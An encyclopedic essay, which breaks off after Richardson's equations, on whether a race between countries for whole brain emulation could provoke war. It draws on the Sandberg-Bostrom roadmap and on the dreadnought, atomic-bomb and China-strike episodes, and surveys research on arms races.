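# Arms races between countries over brain emulation

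## Brain emulation and what an arms race over it would mean

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the function of a particular brain closely enough to do what the brain's owner could do. To make one, engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a model of its cells and connections, and run the model on a computer. No human emulation exists, nor does a complete emulation of a fly or a worm. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1990s about what would follow if somebody succeeded, including what governments might do. If governments came to believe that the first country with working emulations would gain a commanding lead, they might race for the technology, refuse to share it, and fight over it, even if the emulations themselves never hurt anyone.

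### How an emulation would be made

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the steps toward emulating a brain in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that followed a two-day workshop held by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They take the word "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator mimics the low-level workings of one machine so that another can run its software. They distinguish a simulation, which has to match only some of a system's properties, from an emulation, which has to match all the relevant ones, including the internal chain of cause and effect that produces the behavior. A chatbot that writes like a particular person would therefore not count as an emulation of that person. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay on the state of the field, compares language models to airplanes, which fly without copying the feathers and muscles of birds.

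The roadmap depends on the hypothesis that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought. They would need a database of its parts and the rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next. If that is right, much of the work is a matter of scale. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that money can fairly easily buy more scanning and computing, but does less to fill gaps in neuroscience. In a race, a rich government could therefore speed up the work a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether the bottleneck was scanning and computing or neuroscience.

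The first step is scanning, in which technicians would preserve a brain chemically, cut it into pieces and photograph them under a microscope. The thinnest nerve fibers are at most about 50 nanometers across, and the workshop's consensus was that the images would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometers. In 2008 only electron microscopes could achieve that resolution, and they reveal little about the chemical state of a cell. The methods that map wiring at this scale still require dead tissue.

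The next step is translation, in which software would correct distortions in the images, trace each neuron from slice to slice, find the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), and identify cell types. The resulting map of neurons and their connections is called a connectome. A connectome does not fully show how strongly or quickly each part responds, so it is not enough for an emulation. Schons argues that researchers also need recordings from living brains to set those values, and that a shortage of this data, rather than slow computers, is the main obstacle today.

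The last step is to run the model. A computer would update the state of every part thousands of times per second and connect the result to a simulated body and surroundings. The body and surroundings need much less computing power than the brain. How much the brain needs depends on how detailed the model has to be. The roadmap distinguishes eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. Most of the workshop's participants expected an emulation to need a level between 4 and 6, although two thought that early ones might need level 8 or 9. The table gives the roadmap's estimates for one human brain.

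| Level | What the model tracks | Memory, in terabytes | Operations per second | Earliest year that $1 million buys the processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firing of each neuron and state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5 | The same, plus ion channels, currents and voltages | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6 | The same, plus concentrations of metabolites and signaling chemicals | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |

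At level 6, the model divides the brain into 10¹⁶ small compartments and tracks about 100 substances in each, which makes 10¹⁸ quantities. Each quantity takes about 1,000 operations to update, and the computer updates it 10,000 times a second, for a total of 10²⁵ operations per second. These are order-of-magnitude guesses, as Sandberg and Bostrom say. The wide range of years comes from two assumptions about how fast computing gets cheaper.

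The roadmap also estimates that a "Manhattan project" that spent a billion dollars instead of a million would have enough processing power 11 to 19 years sooner. This is one reason to think that states, or companies with the budgets of states, would develop brain emulation first. But the roadmap's dates cover only processing power, and an emulation also needs a good scan and a model to run. Schons finds it plausible that a human emulation will arrive within the next few decades.

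Emulation may also never work. The approach depends on scale separation, meaning that a system's large-scale behavior does not depend on every small-scale detail. Lasers have this property, so an engineer can predict a laser's beam without following each atom, but turbulent fluids do not. If brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect, a model at level 4, 5 or 6 will drift away from anything a real brain would do, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would then be infeasible.

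### What a government would gain

The practical test for a government would be whether an emulation can do all the tasks of some job that people now do, which the roadmap lists among its measures of success. The government would not have to settle whether the emulation is conscious, or whether it is "really" the person whose brain was scanned. An emulation that passed the test would have three properties that no human employee has.

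The first is that emulations could be copied. It takes decades to raise and train a weapons designer or a code-breaker. Once an emulation of one existed, its owner could make another by copying a file. The copy would start with all the original's skills and memories, then diverge from it as the two had different experiences. Computing hardware would limit how many copies could run.

Emulations could also run faster than people. An emulation's speed-up is how many times faster it runs than a biological brain, so one with a speed-up of 100 would do a century of thinking in a year. Governments should probably not expect large speed-ups at first. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that early emulations would run at close to the speed of a real brain, and that faster ones would follow as hardware improved.

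Finally, an emulation's owner could save its state at a given moment and later start identical copies from it. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes two uses for these saved states. An employer could save an emulation when it was rested, informed and working at its best, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Examiners could also check loyalty by putting copies through staged situations and inspecting their software directly, then start as many copies as they liked from a state that had passed. This would appeal to any government worried about spies and defectors. Both uses assume that emulations would accept deletion. Many people would not, and an emulation starts with the attitudes of the person scanned.

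A simple example shows how copying and speed-up combine. Suppose a country runs a million copies at a speed-up of 100. In one year they do

1,000,000 copies × 100 years each = 100 million person-years of work,

or as much as a workforce of 100 million people would do in that year. The hardware bill would be large. A single emulation at level 4 needs 10¹⁸ operations per second to keep pace with a living brain, so the whole population would need 10²⁶. At level 6 it would need 10³³. And 100 million person-years of thinking is worth less than it sounds. Copies of one engineer share that engineer's blind spots, and a wind-tunnel test or a crop trial takes as long as it ever did, however fast the people waiting for the result can think. Still, much of what decides military strength in the long run is research, planning and software, where fewer things have to wait.

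Shulman concludes that a large enough advantage in emulation could quickly give one nation most of the world's economic and military power, and might let it disarm the others. Writers on the subject call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. It is uncertain whether emulation would give any country this advantage, but the argument about war only requires that governments think it might.

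### The vocabulary of races and wars

In an arms race, rival states build up or develop weapons or strategic technology in response to one another, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before the First World War. A contest over brain emulation would fit this definition if each state sped up its work because the other had, even though emulation is not a weapon.

Arms races often grow out of a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. For example, a country that builds missile defenses to protect its cities also makes its rival less able to retaliate, so the rival may build more missiles. The dilemma is worst when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Telling them apart would be hard with emulations, since the same copies could switch from vaccine research to weapons research within a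 day.

Lead time is the time between the first state's success with a technology and the next state's. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, so the American lead time was about four years. The value of a lead depends on how fast its holder can use it. Shulman cites economic models in which emulation makes economies double in size every few weeks. If the leader's economy doubled every four weeks, it would grow about ninetyfold in a six-month lead. Those models are speculative, but people who take them seriously worry about leads of a few months, which would have mattered little in the age of battleships.

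A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The United States and its partners invaded Iraq in 2003 largely on the argument that waiting would let the danger grow. A preemptive strike, by contrast, is a response to an attack that a state thinks is about to happen. The usual example is Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967. An attack on a half-finished emulation project would normally be preventive, since the project would not yet be a threat to anyone.

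### The claim that a race could cause conflict

The central claim is that a race for emulation can cause conflict even if the technology itself harms nobody. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to act while it still can. The rival may have no hostile plans, but it cannot easily prove that or bind itself not to use its future strength. Scholars of war call this difficulty a commitment problem.

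Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reason the same way about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. They argue that racing for such a technology carries a serious risk of war unless a state's rivals do not understand the stakes, do not know about the project, or think they can still win. The argument applies to emulation only if the advantage would come suddenly. If emulations improved slowly and spread widely, other countries could roughly keep pace through projects of their own, and a desperate attack would make little sense.

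Two other worries are often confused with this one. One is that emulations would be dangerous in themselves. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that people who never age could lock in their values for a very long time, in the worst case as a stable totalitarian state, and that a scanned human may be as selfish or cruel as any other. The other worry, raised in the Scientific American opinion piece *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, is that fast, numerous emulations could push biological humans out of the economy altogether.

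A hurried project might also cut corners on safety. The roadmap predicts that researchers will emulate invertebrates, then small mammals, then large ones, partly to investigate safety before they try a human. A team that feared losing a race might skip a stage. Shulman adds that competitors might adopt software changes that raised output but carried some risk of causing insanity in the emulations.

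These are different claims. Even if every emulation were sane, honest and content, and no project skipped a test, a rival state would have as much reason to attack as before, and perhaps more, because dependable emulations are worth more to the country that owns them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports a similar result from a role-playing exercise about advanced AI. Teams often ran strong safety programs and the game still ended badly, because states that had fallen behind started a conflict to keep a rival from locking in its dominance. This is weak evidence about real governments, since players do not risk their own cities, but it does show that the motive occurs readily to people placed in that position.

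A race is not inevitable. 80,000 Hours cites a 2013 forecast by Eth and colleagues, who treated the choice between cooperation and competition as one of the two biggest uncertainties about emulation and thought moderately cooperative use was the most likely outcome.

If a race did happen, it could lead to conflict in several ways. The most direct is a preventive attack on laboratories, data centers or chip factories. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a worried state might choose a limited strike or a cyberattack, hoping to keep the war small. Sabotage and espionage cost less and could begin years earlier. Emulations would be unusually tempting to steal, since a thief who copied a saved state would get a trained worker as well as a design. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) expect the technology to be more destabilizing if computing time is easy to steal. Governments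 could also misread signals, for instance by mistaking a medical brain-mapping program for the last stage of a secret project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a similar danger in AI, where states may not know who is ahead and may fear that the balance is shifting against them. Years of rivalry could make each side more hostile, until an unrelated quarrel set off a war; *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) warns of minor triggers of this kind in a world already destabilized by an AI race. Allies could also fall out over sharing. A country that had paid for part of the scanning might start its own project if its partner refused to hand over the finished emulations.

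## The battleship and atomic races, 1906 to 1964

Historians can trace what each government believed about the other from year to year in two great-power races over new weapons. In the first, Britain and Germany competed to build battleships before the First World War. In the second, the United States raced for the atomic bomb, first against Germany and then against the Soviet Union, and by the early 1960s it also worried about China. The same five questions apply to both races. What advantage did each side expect? When and how did its rivals recognize it? How long did the lead last? Who shared the technology, and who refused? Did anyone consider attacking a rival to stop it, and why did they go ahead or hold back?

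### Dreadnoughts, 1906 to 1914

When the Royal Navy launched HMS Dreadnought in February 1906, it made every other battleship obsolete. Earlier battleships carried four heavy guns and a mixture of lighter ones. Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster than its predecessors, so its captain could choose the range of a fight. Britain owned more of the outdated ships than any other country. Critics at the time and historians since have blamed Admiral John Fisher, the navy's professional head, for giving up Britain's lead, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016).

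Fisher's defense was that other countries would build ships of this design anyway. Congress had authorized two American ships with only big guns in 1905, and Japan had started one. If the old fleet was about to lose its value, Britain would do better to build the new type first, because its shipyards were the fastest in the world. They finished Dreadnought in a little over a year.

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval office, planned for Germany to have two capital ships (battleships and the faster, more thinly armored battle cruisers) for every three British ones (Bönker, 2015, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*). A fleet of that size would have had a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. Tirpitz reasoned that Britain would not risk such a war and would have to accept Germany as an equal among the world empires.

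Neither side could hide its battleships, because parliaments voted the money in public and a ship took two or three years to build. Germany responded to Dreadnought with a navy bill in 1906 that provided for three large ships a year, and a second in 1908 that raised the rate to four. It launched its first dreadnought in March 1908 and had it in service in October 1909, nearly three years after Dreadnought. Bönker writes that the British planned mainly against France and Russia until well after 1906, and that Germany became their main concern only after Japan had destroyed most of the Russian fleet and Britain had settled its quarrels with France and Russia.

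In 1909, British ministers suspected that Germany was secretly building faster than its published schedule. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by 1912. The cabinet had been arguing over whether to order four ships or six that year, and it ended up ordering eight. Germany had 13 in service at the end of 1912, so Britain had sped up the race by responding to an overestimate. The Liberal government raised taxes to pay for the ships, which set off a constitutional crisis. Germany found it much harder to raise money.

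The Germans, for their part, feared that the Royal Navy would attack before their fleet was ready. Tirpitz had always expected a "danger zone," a period of years when the fleet would be large enough to provoke Britain but too small to defend itself. The fear had some basis. In 1904 and again in 1908, Fisher suggested to King Edward VII that the navy should "Copenhagen" the German fleet, meaning that it should repeat what the British did in 1807, when they bombarded neutral Copenhagen and carried off the Danish navy. By Fisher's account, the king told him he must be mad. In 1905 Arthur Lee, a junior navy minister, said in a speech that the navy would strike before the enemy had read the declaration of war in the newspapers. In early 1907 a rumor that Fisher was coming caused a panic in the port of Kiel, and some parents kept their children home from school.

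No British cabinet took up the idea. Britain had less reason to strike than the Germans supposed, because it could stay ahead by building more ships. An attack would also have started the war that the fleet was supposed to deter, and might have turned neutral countries against Britain. The talk still did harm, because German leaders could not know that Fisher was speaking only for himself.

Britain and Germany discussed an agreement to limit building several times. Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin in February 1912, and Winston Churchill, by then the navy minister, later proposed a "naval holiday," a year in which neither country would start a new battleship. Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance and that the holiday proposals were propaganda. Britain wanted to stay clearly superior at a lower cost, and Germany would not formally accept inferiority. Successive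 German chancellors favored a deal, but Tirpitz could block one. Shipbuilders, newspapers and navy leagues in each country also had an interest in continuing the race.

Britain did not try to keep the dreadnought to itself. The basic idea was visible in any photograph, and British shipyards took orders for dreadnoughts from Brazil, Chile and the Ottoman Empire and built a battle cruiser for Japan, Britain's ally. Any country with the money could have a dreadnought within a few years, so countries competed on how many they could afford.

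On that measure Britain won easily. History Learning Site counts 29 British dreadnoughts to 17 German ones by 1914. Bönker, who includes battle cruisers and ships still under construction, counts 45 to 26. Germany would have needed 30 to reach Tirpitz's ratio of two to three. Well-informed people in both countries could see the outcome almost from the start, and in 1912 and 1913 Germany began to put its money into the army.

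Historians disagree about how much the race contributed to the war. World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race* treats it as one of many causes, and not the main one. Bönker argues that the race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, since diplomats had by then learned to set it aside. But he thinks it left Britain and Germany distrustful and hostile, and that losing it fed a panic among German elites about their country's decline. Without that panic, he believes, Germany would not have taken the risks it took in July 1914. Scholars of German policy tend to treat the naval challenge as serious, while many historians of the Royal Navy now play it down and emphasize Britain's worldwide commitments. The timing supports an indirect effect at most, since war came after the naval race had cooled and began with a quarrel in the Balkans.

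### The race against a German bomb

German chemists discovered in December 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split in two, and within months physicists in several countries saw that the energy released might make a bomb. Many of those in Britain and America were refugees from Hitler who knew how good their former colleagues in Germany were. Their first aim was to make sure that Germany would not be the only country with the weapon.

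Britain started the first concerted atomic bomb program, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). The United States began what became the Manhattan Project in October 1941, and Britain joined it as a junior partner in 1943. By then the race was largely one-sided. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, notes that Germany decided in 1942 not to make a serious effort. Its physicists continued a small reactor project but never got the reactor to run.

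The Allies found this out in late 1944, when American investigators following the army into Strasbourg read the papers of a leading German physicist. The Manhattan Project did not slow down. By then it employed more than 100,000 people, and its leaders saw other uses for the bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left because the original reason for the project was gone, but hardly anyone followed him. Overestimates of the rival's progress had driven the work, as they had with the German dreadnoughts. The error was harder to correct this time because laboratories are much easier to hide than battleships.

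The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. Holloway judges that President Truman used the bomb mainly to make Japan surrender, but also believed it would help him deal with Stalin. Stalin knew about the project from spies, and Truman had hinted at a new weapon when they met at Potsdam in July. But the Soviet bomb effort stayed small until Hiroshima, when Stalin saw what the weapon did and concluded that the Americans meant to use it to dictate the peace. Two weeks after the bombing, he signed a decree that turned the Soviet project into a crash program.

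The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, twenty months after the target date its government had set in 1946 but several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable. The United States had held its monopoly for four years, less time than its leaders had expected.

The United States gained less from its years of atomic monopoly than one might expect. In mid-1946 it had only nine bombs. In May 1949 a committee of officers reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, on the likely effects of an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not defeat the Soviet Union, and that it might make the population more willing to fight. The war plan that the chiefs approved that December assumed that Soviet armies would overrun most of Western Europe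 and that the allies would have to fight their way back, as they had in 1944.

American diplomats hoped that the bomb would make the Soviets more accommodating at the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945, but Stalin had decided that any concession would look like weakness, and he became more stubborn. Holloway concludes that the bomb made Soviet leaders both more cautious about war and less willing to compromise. The United States' four-year lead in atomic weapons did not give it a decisive strategic advantage, because it had too few bombs, and too few ways of delivering them, to impose its will.

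### Sharing the secret, or refusing

In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in Quebec to pool their countries' work on the bomb, and in 1944 they agreed that full collaboration should continue after the war. The agreements were secret, and most members of Congress had never heard of them when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act. The act prohibited giving atomic weapons information to any foreign country, including Britain, and allowed the death penalty for the worst violations.

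British ministers were angry and worried about having to depend on American goodwill. In January 1947 a small group of them secretly decided to build a British bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. Congress did not allow full cooperation again until 1958. The refusal had delayed Britain by several years, cost it a great deal of money, and produced one more independent nuclear program.

The Soviet Union had obtained much of the information the act was supposed to protect. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one used on Nagasaki. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two.

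Some scientists had wanted to involve the Soviet Union from the beginning. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August to warn them about a postwar arms race. He wanted them to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it, because he thought this would make Stalin more likely to accept international control. Neither leader took his advice.

After the war, American policy moved surprisingly far toward Bohr's position. In January 1946 the secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, wrote most of its report. He proposed giving the dangerous activities to an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, so that no country would carry them out. The authority would own uranium mines, run the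 plants that made bomb material, inspect for secret work, and license harmless uses. An inspector who found anyone else mining or enriching uranium would not have to guess their intentions. The plan relied on the belief that good uranium ore was rare, which turned out to be wrong.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. In June 1946 Baruch proposed an authority that would own and control every dangerous stage of nuclear production, from mining to enrichment (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by Los Alamos, Baruch had added punishments for violators to the plan and removed the right of the Security Council's permanent members to veto those punishments. Under his plan the United States would begin to destroy its bombs only after the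 system was in place.

The Soviet Union was sure to be outvoted in the Security Council, disliked foreign inspectors, and was secretly building a bomb. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that the United States destroy its weapons first and that the parties work out controls afterward. Each government was asking the other to give up its protection first. The Americans feared that the Soviets would cheat once the United States had disarmed. The Soviets feared that inspectors would map their country and stop their bomb program, and that the Americans would then find a reason to keep their own bombs.

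Baruch forced a vote at the end of 1946 and won it, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Moscow, which rejected it. Oppenheimer thought Baruch had offered a negotiating position rather than a basis for agreement. A softer version would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined," citing years of growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world, and find that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had. Even so, the United States had seriously considered giving up its atomic monopoly, and the British and German navies never came close to a similar concession.

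### Calls for preventive war

If the monopoly was going to end and no agreement was possible, the one remaining option was to use the bomb while only one side had it. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, shows that the idea had more support among American officers than they usually admitted. Air power theory supported striking first, because there was no reliable defense against bombers and the surest protection was to destroy them on the ground.

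General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, justified striking first by arguing that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction, and that destroying the force before it can be used is self-defense. By that standard, Fisher would have been entitled to sink the German fleet in 1908. In 1947 a board of scientists and officers that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States rethink what counts as aggression and be ready to strike first. The Joint Chiefs bracketed the paragraphs containing this recommendation so that Truman would notice them, and left the decision to him.

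He did not take it up. Truman wrote later that war prevents nothing except peace. Gentile gives two reasons why preventive war never became policy. Americans believed that their country should not throw the first punch, and nobody could say whether Soviet speeches predicting the end of capitalism, or the first Soviet bomb test, would be enough to justify it. The planners' own figures were a further reason, because an attack that left most Soviet industry standing and the Soviet army in control of Europe would have begun a long war instead of preventing one.

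The Soviet test in 1949 brought the argument into public view. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace." The administration disowned the speech. When Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview soon afterward, the head of the Air Force removed him from his post. NSC 68, a secret review of American strategy, had also considered a preventive attack in the spring of 1950. It rejected the idea on the grounds that an attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender and that most Americans would find it repugnant.

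### The hydrogen bomb and the length of leads

The Soviet test also forced the United States to decide whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb, which uses an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite a second, far more powerful reaction. Los Alamos had worked on the idea since the war without finding a workable design. In October 1949 a committee of scientific advisers chaired by Oppenheimer opposed a crash program. They considered the weapon unnecessary and morally wrong, and most hoped that American restraint would set an example. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested asking other countries to promise not to develop it. They pointed out that a violation would be hard to hide, because a country would have to test the bomb and others could detect the test.

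The Joint Chiefs replied that the United States could not tolerate a Soviet monopoly. Truman asked his advisers whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. When they said yes, he ended the meeting within minutes, and on January 31, 1950 he announced that the work would go ahead. The fear of a rival program was correct this time, unlike the earlier American fear of a German bomb. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, was among the people best placed to judge how Stalin's government would have responded to American restraint. He wrote decades later that it would have seen restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, though this is one man's judgment.

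The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and in 1954 it exploded one that was more than 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate design in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

These tests gradually ended the discussion of preventive war. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a private memorandum whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment, if the cost of deterring the Soviets became unbearable. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider provoking a war. By then a war could have destroyed American cities too. Eisenhower told reporters that August that he would not listen to anyone who proposed preventive war, and around the turn of the year he approved a security policy that ruled it out. Holloway finds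 that by the mid-1950s the leaders of the nuclear powers each regarded nuclear war as unacceptable and knew the others did too.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the brain emulation roadmap, listed the years in which states acquired several such technologies. The dates of the tests, launches and deployments give the following leads for five of them.

| Technology and milestone | First | Second | Lead time |
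|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, first test | United States, July 16, 1945 | Soviet Union, August 29, 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb, first test of a full two-stage design | United States, November 1, 1952 | Soviet Union, November 22, 1955 | 37 months |
| Intercontinental missile, first full-range flight | Soviet Union, August 21, 1957 | United States, November 28, 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite, first in orbit | Soviet Union, October 4, 1957 | United States, January 31, 1958 | 4 months |
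| Missile with several independently aimed warheads, first deployed | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1974 or 1975 | 4 to 5 years |

The size of a country's lead depends on the milestone chosen. If the Soviet test of August 1953 counts as a hydrogen bomb, as it does in Bostrom's table, the American lead shrinks from 37 months to nine. For the intercontinental missile, the winner also depends on the milestone. The Soviet Union flew one first, but the United States had missiles on alert slightly earlier, in late 1959, and Bostrom's table puts the United States ahead. A government in the middle of a race would have had the same trouble deciding whether it was behind.

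None of these leads let one superpower disarm the other. It took years to turn a first success into a force large enough to matter, and by then the rival had caught up or come close. Emulation would be more dangerous if that delay were short, as it is in the growth models that Shulman cites.

### Whether to attack China's program, 1963 and 1964

Mao Zedong decided to build a bomb in January 1955, during a crisis with the United States over islands held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan. The next year he gave colleagues a defensive reason: "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing." The remark appears in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr 2014), a collection of declassified documents. The Soviet Union helped at first and promised a sample bomb, but it began to withdraw its help in 1959 and never delivered the sample.

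One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought China's first nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. Kennedy feared the political effects more than an attack on America. Asian governments might move closer to Beijing, and India or Japan might build their own bombs. American analysts disagreed about the danger. Intelligence officers at the State Department and researchers at RAND, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, expected a nuclear China to be cautious. A Pentagon office warned that by 1980 a serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans.

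*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000), the fullest study of the episode, shows that Kennedy's officials went beyond talking about an attack on China. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to put pressure on China, including propaganda, a blockade, sabotage, air strikes, and the use of a nuclear weapon on a Chinese target. General Curtis LeMay, who signed the cover note and was known for his aggressive views, called open military force unrealistic. He thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the result was a wider war or a quick Chinese surrender.

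The administration therefore approached the Soviet Union. In May 1963 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, proposed a private exchange about China to the Soviet ambassador, who changed the subject to West Germany. At a meeting in June, William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, raised the possibility of an "accidental drop" on the Chinese facilities. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) cites a diary entry by the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission as evidence, and notes that such an accident would have been hard to stage deep inside China. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He said countries became more restrained once they had the bomb, and that those without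 it shouted the loudest.

Taiwan was more willing. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its ruler, came to Washington in September and offered commandos if the Americans would fly them in. Kennedy, who had approved the disastrous Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba two years earlier, asked whether 300 to 500 men could get as far as Baotou without being shot down. The two governments nevertheless set up a group to study the idea. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that they suggested considering nuclear weapons instead.

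In April 1964, Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, wrote the first careful civilian study of an attack on China's nuclear facilities. He compared an American air raid, a Taiwanese air raid, sabotage by agents in China, and a parachute drop of about 100 Taiwanese commandos. He wrote that a successful attack would remove India's most immediate reason to build a bomb and deny China the prestige of having one. But the United States might not know where all the facilities were. Even a successful strike would delay China by perhaps four or five years, after which it would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defenses. China might attack Taiwan or American bases in return, and much of the world would regard the United States as the aggressor. Johnson concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify those risks.

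Walt Rostow, Johnson's superior, sent the study to the White House with a note, *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964), in which he described the study as the broad consensus of the agencies involved. Bundy was not persuaded and thought Rostow's office was playing down the political effects of a Chinese bomb.

At a lunch on September 15, 1964, Bundy, the secretaries of state and defense, and CIA director John McCone decided they would rather let China test its bomb than make an unprovoked attack alone. McCone dictated his *Memorandum for the Record* (1964) two days later. The group would reconsider an attack if fighting broke out for some other reason. They also wanted to approach Moscow once more, and President Johnson agreed the same day. When Bundy saw the Soviet ambassador on September 25, the ambassador already took a Chinese bomb for granted.

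Burr and Richelson think this answer effectively settled the matter. They add that the president was campaigning as the peace candidate and did not want a war with China while the conflict in Vietnam was growing, though they cannot say how much the election influenced the decision. Robert Johnson's argument also mattered because it undermined the belief that a nuclear China would be intolerable, which was the reason for seeking military options.

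China tested its bomb on October 16, 1964. In late August the CIA had predicted the test would not come before the end of the year. Its analysts assumed the bomb would use plutonium and believed China's only working plutonium reactor was at Baotou. Chemists instead found enriched uranium in dust that American aircraft collected from the explosion. The uranium had come from a plant at Lanzhou that the analysts knew about but considered behind schedule. Baotou, the site Kennedy had asked Chiang about, had no plutonium reactor.

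## What research found about arms races and war, 1958 to 2026

The naval race before 1914 contributed at most indirectly to the First World War, and the atomic races did not end in war. A few cases cannot show what usually happens, so political scientists have compared larger numbers of races. They have also modeled when a government would gain by attacking a rival that is about to overtake it.

### Huntington's thirteen races

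Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, asked when arms races lead to war and when they substitute for it. He listed thirteen between 1840 and his own time, starting with a naval race between France and England. He thought the danger of war was greatest near the start of a race, at one or two points. The first comes when a state notices its rival's buildup and has to decide whether to arm, look for allies, attack, or do nothing. If it does nothing, a second comes when it later rushes to recover its position, because the rival may decide to fight while it is still ahead. Huntington's example is the late British and French response to German rearmament in the 1930s. A race that gets past this stage becomes safer, in his view, because each side learns to expect the other's regular increases.

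The Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, and its editors added a table of how each race ended. Of the twelve that were over, five ended in war after an average of about five years, three ended in arms control after about eleven, and four petered out after about twenty. The table gives Huntington less support than it appears to, because a war cuts a race short, so the races that ended in war would tend to be short even if the danger were the same every year. All five also ended in one of the two world wars, so they are closer to two independent cases than to five.

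Huntington's best-known distinction is between quantitative races, in which states build more of the same weapons, and qualitative races, in which they replace old weapons with better ones. He considered quantitative races more dangerous because they take a growing share of each country's money and men, and governments stir up hostility to justify the sacrifice. One side also tends to gain a lasting lead, and the side about to fall behind may prefer to fight. In a qualitative race, each new weapon gives the loser of the last round a fresh start.

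An emulation race would be qualitative, so by this reasoning it should be fairly safe. Huntington wrote that the fear of a decisive breakthrough had "virtually no basis in recent experience," for two reasons. Scientists working separately on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time. And a new weapon takes years to go from first design to large numbers, which gives the rival time to find out and start its own program. The second reason might not apply to emulation, because an owner with enough computers could copy a working one at once. So whether Huntington's optimism applies here depends mostly on how close together the leading projects would finish.

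### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and pacifist who died in 1953, was the first to describe arms races mathematically. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, sets out his two equations:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

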